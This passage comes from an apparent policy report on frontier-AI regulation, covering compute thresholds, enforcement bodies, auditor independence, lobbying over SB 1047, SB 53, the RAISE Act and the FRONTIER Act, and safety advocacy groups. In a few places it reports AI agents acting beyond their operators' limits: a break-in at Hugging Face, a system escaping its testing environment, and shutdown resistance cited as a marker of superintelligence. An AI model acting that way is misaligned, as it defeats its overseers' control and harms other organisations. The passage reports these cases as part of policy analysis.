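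The division between federal expertise and state authority would matter most in a case near the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.3 x 10^26 operations but claims to have used 9 x 10^25, which would put the model outside California's law. An estimate from Epoch AI could not show which figure was right, because it might be off by a factor of two. If an employee tipped off the attorney general, the office could subpoena the company's computing logs. It would then need someone who could judge from the chip-hours and utilisation whether the company's figure was plausible.

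The federal centre probably has such a person on its staff, but it has no right to see the logs. It could help only if California asked and officials in Washington allowed it. The NSA might test the same model for cyber capabilities without asking how much compute was used to train it.

Reporting incidents to the centre and the NSA is also voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The October guidance asks developers to report "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks the limits its operator set. The definition would cover an agent that broke into another company's systems on its own initiative. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that it excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent.

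California's reports are compulsory, but its definition of an incident is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would have to qualify on other grounds, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The experts may therefore hear of an incident only if the company chooses to tell them, and the state office may receive no report at all. SB 53 lets California pass the reports it receives to the federal government, so people who can interpret them would at least see the serious ones.

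### Who pays the auditor?

Illinois makes up for a lack of expertise in government with yearly independent audits. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and their factories then polluted less.

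Illinois could copy the payment scheme by collecting a fee from each developer and choosing the auditor itself. Rechecking an audit would be harder than measuring a chimney a second time, because deciding whether a company has followed its own safety framework takes judgement. The state would also need a few experts of its own to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

A public register of auditors would be a more modest safeguard. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before performing any AI audit that state law requires. Members of the public could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. Such a register could expose bad auditors over time, but it wouldn't change who pays them. SB 53 requires no audits, so the register alone would not make frontier developers undergo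 them.

The Great American AI Act would have the federal centre license auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing would bring public expertise to private audits and give the centre its first enforcement power, though only over auditors.

For now, developers mostly set the terms of their own oversight. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that several companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, agreeing to work with "independent auditors". The administration has not said how it will check that they do. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them altogether.

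Limited access matters more now that many models work as agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking may record a success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way. Evaluators need a record of every step, and the developer can decide whether to provide it.

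### What the British institute does without powers

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal powers over developers either, and it also needs their consent to access unreleased models. Yet OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. According to Transformer, neither report lists any found by the American centre.

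Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the loan and starts from $15 million for the centre, while the Associated Press starts from the $10 million that Congress provides. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, roughly what IFP thinks the American centre needs. Transformer adds that the institute has more than three times as many staff.

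A list of credited vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure because developers decide what to print in their reports. The American centre was also under instructions not to publish, and may have passed on findings privately or in classified form. But the British record shows that a tester without legal powers can get companies to fix problems if it finds ones their own staff missed, and companies have a selfish reason to welcome this help.

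The institute also seems to have more influence within its own government than the American centre has in Washington. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. But it could not have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing a model with an unfixed flaw, and it cannot require access if a company no longer wants to cooperate.

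### Four things an enforcer needs

An enforcer needs staff who understand the models, access to the models and records, the authority to act, and enough independence to report an unwelcome result, and it may have some of these without the others.

| Body | Expertise | Access | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing centre | Strong, but few staff | By agreement with developers | None over developers | Weak: the White House has removed a director and halted reports |
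| NSA | Strong in cybersecurity | By agreement, up to 30 days before release | Decides which models are "covered" | Part of the Department of War; its benchmark is secret |
| Export-control bureau | Strong on chips | Can require information from licence applicants | Can restrict exports | Answers to the commerce secretary |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | No dedicated AI unit under SB 53 | Company reports; subpoenas in an investigation | Lawsuits for up to $1 million per violation | Outside federal control; voters elect the attorney general |
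| New York's new office and attorney general | Still to be built | Company filings and incident reports | Lawsuits for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developers must pay for the office but can't choose its staff |
| Illinois's private auditors | Depends on the firm | What the audit requires | None; they report their findings | The developer chooses and pays them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong, with a larger staff | By agreement with developers | None | Part of government; relies on companies' goodwill |
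| EU AI Office | Growing | Legal right to documents and models | Fines and recalls | Part of the Commission, which also promotes AI |

More money would mainly improve the first column. With $100 million a year, the federal centre could hire many more testers, but it would still need permission to use them. A law could grant access and authority quickly, as the European law did, but recruiting experts takes years. Independence may be the hardest to secure, since it depends on who can dismiss the director, who can stop a report, and whether the agency can survive a dispute with its funders.

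The government made almost no use of technical expertise when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The centre appears to have tested the model a few days before the government forced the model offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision.

### Closer to the White House

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters dispatch citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to answer informally to a White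 House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

There is a good argument for the move. The experts played almost no part in the most important federal decision about AI that year, because the president was listening to other people. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made. Supporters also think that a more prominent centre would get more money. Leung's post as the prime minister's adviser does not appear to have stopped the British institute from finding flaws, which helps their case.

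Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration presents model safety as a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and leaves less room for concerns such as privacy and civil rights. Staff at the federal centre also have reason to be cautious, because a director lost his job after four days and the president they would be advising has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

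The critics' argument is stronger for now. Moving closer to the president gives the centre influence only if he wants to hear its findings, while the loss of candour affects everyone else who relies on its work, including the states. A state attorney general who suspects that a developer has understated a risk could use a published federal assessment as evidence, but not a finding that stays inside the White House.

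Congress could let the centre's leaders advise the White House and still keep its reports candid. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish, which would help it keep staff. To protect the reports' candour, the law would also need to make the centre publish its findings, except for dangerous technical details, and give the director a fixed term that the White House could cut short only for misconduct.

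## How has lobbying changed the laws?

Lobbying has changed the American AI bills a great deal, but it has hardly changed their compute threshold. SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the leading federal bill all use 10^26 operations. People argued mostly about what a developer must do after crossing that threshold, and most of the changes in California and New York lightened those duties.

It is hard to prove that lobbying caused a particular change. The best evidence is a written request, matching text in the next draft, and a legislator who acknowledges the connection. Some amendments to SB 1047 have all three. For most other changes, the only evidence is the timing and the reasons politicians gave.

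### California drops the ban and keeps the number

SB 1047's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a group that works on catastrophic risks. When Senator Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models trained with enough compute to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have kept the bill current as training methods improved, but a start-up could not easily tell whether it applied. Wiener later removed it and added the $100 million cost test, which clearly exempted small companies.

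Developers of open models objected to the shutdown provision because they cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. An amendment limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control.

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its requests included dropping a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August, Wiener dropped the division and restricted financial penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. He said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all of them, which is unusually clear evidence that lobbying changed a bill.

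Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Its supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill's original performance clause would have met this objection at least for efficient general-purpose models.

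A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold and no way to cover a dangerous model below it, so his objection to using size can't fully explain his veto of SB 1047. He had also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions, and SB 53's duties are much lighter. He may have believed that a crude measure should trigger only modest duties, or he may have wanted a law the industry could accept. The public record doesn't show which mattered more to him.

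| Provision | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 10^26 operations, or enough compute to perform as well | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | 10^26 operations; heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Changing the number | No fixed date | A state agency could do so from 2027 | Only the legislature can |
| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk | No release at unreasonable risk | No ban; the developer follows its own framework |
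| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | For breaking disclosure duties or the developer's own framework |
| Shutdown | Required | Required for copies the developer controls | None |
| Outside checks | Yearly certification by the developer, under penalty of perjury | Yearly independent audits | None |

The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto emphasized transparency and letting outsiders check companies' claims, which gave Wiener a basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. One of the report's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 still required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. It is less clear who obtained that change. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the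 European code of practice or an agreement with the federal government. The final law contains a smaller concession of this kind, letting the state accept an equivalent federal procedure for incident reports.

### New York copies the compromise

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition, the compute-spending test and most of the fines. The amendments kept the legislature's 72-hour reporting deadline and created the new enforcement office.

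Technology companies had lobbied Hochul to weaken or veto the bill. She said the changes would give leading technology states a common standard. She also had a legal reason to stay close to California, because President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws that same month. Lobbying probably made her more willing to cut the bill, but much of the replacement text came from California's law, so New York also adopted the concessions Wiener had made to get that law signed.

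Legislators don't always copy the weaker version. Illinois later required the yearly audits that California had dropped.

### What each side got in Brussels

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral had campaigned against regulating the underlying models, and one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister.

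The negotiators kept binding rules but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk. Industry got light duties for most models, and developers of open models outside that category are exempt from some documentation requirements. Groups that wanted binding safety rules got the systemic-risk duties, which also cover open models. The three governments had their own reasons to protect national companies, so Mistral's lobbying doesn't fully explain the concessions.

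Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outside interests in 2023. Industry had 84 and civil society 12. The group also put the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, though this covers all digital policy. These figures measure access better than success, since industry did not get rid of the binding duties despite having most of the meetings.

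The code of practice, which tells developers how to comply, went through three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Companies had separate workshops with the independent experts who wrote it, while most civil society groups took part in larger meetings. Safety advocates did well on the most severe risks. The code requires developers to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Groups concerned with discrimination and other fundamental rights did worse, because the final version only requires developers to consider those risks. Meta still refused to sign the code.

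### Congress tries to displace the state laws

Many technology companies want preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same matter, because they prefer one set of rules to fifty. The first attempts in Congress offered very little regulation in exchange. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But the industry had still lost on one of its main requests. An attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill also failed, according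 to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then tried to do it without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to a new litigation task force at the Justice Department. It also told Commerce to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with such laws. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and SB 53 was still in force in May 2026. By then, according to National Law Review, the task force existed but Commerce hadn't finished its list.

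#### The June draft

According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. Their discussion draft of 4 June 2026, the Great American AI Act, offered safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on states enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026).

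The main duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

Two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, objected to the preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks.

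Safety advocates were also unhappy with the draft, though it contained much of what they wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, had begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state earlier that week, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little protection to justify displacing state laws.

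#### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was split into 11 bills because it would otherwise have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. The drafters also changed the content. The last column below is based on press reports of Trahan's later revision.

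| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Has trained a frontier model; revenue above $500 million in the previous year | More than 10^26 operations; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | No change reported |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Yearly audit; continuing assessment by a licensed organisation for the largest developers | Adds audits of AI-driven AI research |
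| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development | Duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only laws weaker than the federal one |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No expiry date | No change reported |

The preemption clause became narrower but permanent between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. The June draft targeted California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Act would preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 permanently, instead of for three years as in the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as targets.

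The wording may not achieve that. Under the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states may not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the covered areas. A court could read "new" as exempting existing laws. The clause also doesn't mention whistleblower protection, and it doesn't clearly prevent a state from penalising the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done. It does seem to bar states from requiring approval before training, so they probably could not create a licensed ceiling.

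The bill's money tests also changed which companies have duties. A laboratory that spent $2 billion over three years and earned $100 million would not have had the main duties in June, but has them under the FRONTIER Act. This partly adopts the argument for regulating companies by their AI spending, but spending counts only if the company has also trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Alder, the invented laboratory with a dangerous and very efficient model, spends enough for the bill's highest tier but would have no duties, because none of its models crosses the compute threshold. The bill's obligations depend on compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena describes them as depending on what a system can do.

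The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold without a new law, but not lower it. The official would have to take better algorithms into account, but if these made it possible to train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, the official could not lower it to cover them.

Other provisions go further than the state laws. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whose contents California leaves almost entirely to developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation". The assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own plan. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident,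 even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have qualified if OpenAI had trained the models with enough compute.

#### A power to stop training

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If Congress passed it, crossing a compute threshold would for the first time expose an American developer to an order to stop training. Disobeying could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

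An order would go through several steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and normally gives the company a chance to respond and fix the problem.
2. A provisional order takes effect for up to 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
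4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

An order would normally also cover later models that the company trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by distilling the restricted model into a smaller one.

LawAI had called for legislation to replace the improvised use of export controls against Anthropic, partly because Anthropic had no proper chance to defend itself. The bill would make the new procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This protection is limited because courts could not normally review a provisional order, which could last more than twice as long as the 18 days of restrictions on Anthropic. A future administration could also try to avoid the procedure by claiming to act on other grounds.

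### Lobbying, incidents or votes?

Several people claimed credit for the July bill. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, said it had "developed and championed" the independent verification model. The June draft already included licensed verifiers, so if Fathom's influence was decisive, it came before the public consultation. Fathom did not get everything it wanted. It would like the government to have tools for making companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving an AI model they assessed. This should make it easier to recruit verifiers, but it gives them less reason to be careful.

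Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported both versions, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the text, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). He didn't say which changes they had obtained. The narrower preemption clause addresses some of the criticism from the summer, and the advocates' campaign may have influenced it, but they had asked for no preemption, and the bill made preemption permanent.

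In the same press release, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, justified the bill by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. OpenAI had acknowledged on 21 July that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's text is dated the next day and runs to 74 pages, so the incident can't have shaped much of it, though it helped the sponsors make their case. Mythos is more likely to have influenced the bill, because Trahan named it as a reason for joining Obernolte before the June draft appeared.

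Some provisions can be explained without a lobbying victory. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large AI developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. Preemption and any power to block a model are more divisive, and those provisions changed most from one bill to the next.

Trahan's November revision favoured the advocates much more clearly. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could go further than Congress, which answers Carson's main complaint. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Companies do much of that work internally, before they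 release anything.

The safety groups had pressed Trahan since June, and the summer's incidents had strengthened their case. But Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress. Trahan had accepted preemption when she needed Republican votes, and from January she would need far fewer of them. The election probably best explains the timing, and the advocates' campaign helps explain the content.

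### Where the federal bills stand

None of these federal proposals is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

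Some rival bills would not rely on compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a new safety agency. It defines superintelligence by abilities, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would revive SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Wiener, who will be in Congress from January, wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify, with fines for violations.

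Democratic majorities won't be enough to pass a strict law. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and new AI legislation will have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate were in favour, supporters would still need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

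## How do safety advocates relate to the AI companies?

Safety advocates want anything from a published risk report to a worldwide halt. AI companies have at different times endorsed advocates' bills, funded advocacy groups and taken legal action against them. Anthropic backed SB 53 and has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits in 2025, and in 2026 it endorsed its own employees' call for the means to slow AI down. Some critics think these ties help large companies write rules against their competitors, while others think the ties make advocates ask for too little.

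### From disclosure to a halt

Encode and the Secure AI Project have mainly pushed for disclosure laws. They sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps draft a bill and campaigns for it. Encode started as a youth organisation and had three full-time employees in 2025. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says Elon Musk doesn't fund it. OpenAI has complained that Encode doesn't disclose all its donors.

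Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to regulate AI and opposes a ban on state AI laws. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, co-founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Public First has an advocacy arm, Public First Action, and ties to two super PACs, one for each party. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates.

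The Future of Life Institute has called for stricter limits over time. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute its largest known gift in 2021, in cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Musk was an early donor. Anthony Aguirre, who proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human*, co-founded the institute.

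ControlAI, founded by Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, lobbies legislators, particularly in Britain, to prevent the development of superintelligence. PauseAI organises protests for an international treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful general systems until developers know how to make them safe. MIRI goes furthest, with a draft treaty that would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's past donors include Buterin, the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

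Encode and the Secure AI Project accepted a trigger at 10^26 FLOP with fairly modest duties. Miotti, Aguirre and MIRI want ceilings.

Some donors to safety advocates have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, has donated to MIRI, which wants to stop the work of companies like Anthropic. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, invested in the same round.

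### Company support for California's bills

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, KQED reported. Anthropic (2025) argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with each other, and that a law would let them compete while they all disclosed. It added that the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed.

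Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold an "acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. It also wanted the bill to go further by having developers give more detail about their tests and letting regulators update the rules. OpenAI did not endorse the bill (Fortune, 2025).

A year later both companies supported two more California bills, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Anthropic endorsed them first, and OpenAI followed in the hours before Newsom signed them in September 2026. AB 1405 creates the public register of AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a commission to write voluntary safety standards and creates a system of "independent verification organisations" to assess AI models. These organisations must have relevant expertise and be independent of the companies they assess.

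Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Neither law makes a frontier developer hire an auditor, so the companies' support committed them to very little. The laws could still matter if a later statute requires audits, because California would already have a way to identify qualified auditors.

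### Anthropic's money

Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed the policies it expected the group to promote: transparency for frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a federal framework. The group would oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit or meant to hold back smaller developers.

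Accounts differ on what Anthropic's first $20 million gift was for. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it as support for a group that backs congressional candidates. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said that both gifts were restricted to public education and policy work and that neither could be used to influence an election.

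Both accounts may be accurate, because a restricted gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* that Public First Action had given $50,000 to an affiliated super PAC before Anthropic's first donation. Anthropic employees had given $168,500 of their own money to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act.

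Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's first gift was therefore less than a quarter of the total. The second gift raises Anthropic's share to about 40 percent, if the group received nothing else in July. A group could survive losing a donor of that size, but it would have noticeably less money.

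Between the two gifts, Anthropic began calling for stricter regulation. In July it wrote that transparency alone was not enough, and that governments should be able to verify safety claims, impose civil penalties and eventually slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the summer of 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in his lawsuit to stop OpenAI, which he co-founded, from restructuring into a more conventional business.

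OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests. *OpenAI #15*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, reprints them with its author's hostile comments. Some of the requests were about Musk, including any donations he had made to Encode. OpenAI also asked for the names of all Encode's funders, with dates and amounts, and for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI. Calvin said OpenAI had asked him for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

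Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode. He said lawyers usually begin with a broad request for "all" documents and narrow it in negotiation. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Calvin answered that OpenAI could have asked only about Musk. His lawyers objected to the broader requests, and he says OpenAI never replied.

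NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed. One was the Midas Project, which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said he had no part in the Musk case, and that complying would have meant listing the journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to.

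OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money, but that doesn't explain why it needed Encode's communications about a state bill, especially if, as Calvin says, Musk had nothing to do with it. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas burdened an organisation with three employees much more than they burdened OpenAI. Calvin kept most of the story to himself until Newsom signed SB 53 because he didn't want to distract from the bill.

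The restructuring also left OpenAI with a very large charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, so a group that criticises OpenAI may now be criticising a potential donor. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board, and that nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the foundation partly because of the subpoenas.

### Employees who signed

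On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then move too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

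The signatories wanted governments and companies to prepare a slowdown in case it became necessary, but did not call for an immediate one. Preparation was needed because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement.

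A copy of the list from the first day, in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). Support varied by company in a count quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*:

| Company | Signatories counted | Employees, from LinkedIn | Share |
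|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares of employees who signed are rough, and some who didn't sign may have agreed. But the figures don't show that most employees of frontier companies want a slowdown, or even a plan for one. They are better evidence of the views of senior researchers, who signed at a higher rate.

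Employees can also put pressure on their own employer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew from a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, after many of the company's employees objected, NDTV Profit reported. They got a specific result from someone they worked with, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government to negotiate with other governments, which is much harder to bring about.

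Lawmakers who had led the drafting of three state AI safety laws soon made a similar appeal. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, they asked frontier developers to work together on pacing development. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. None of their own laws requires companies to slow down together.

### People who move

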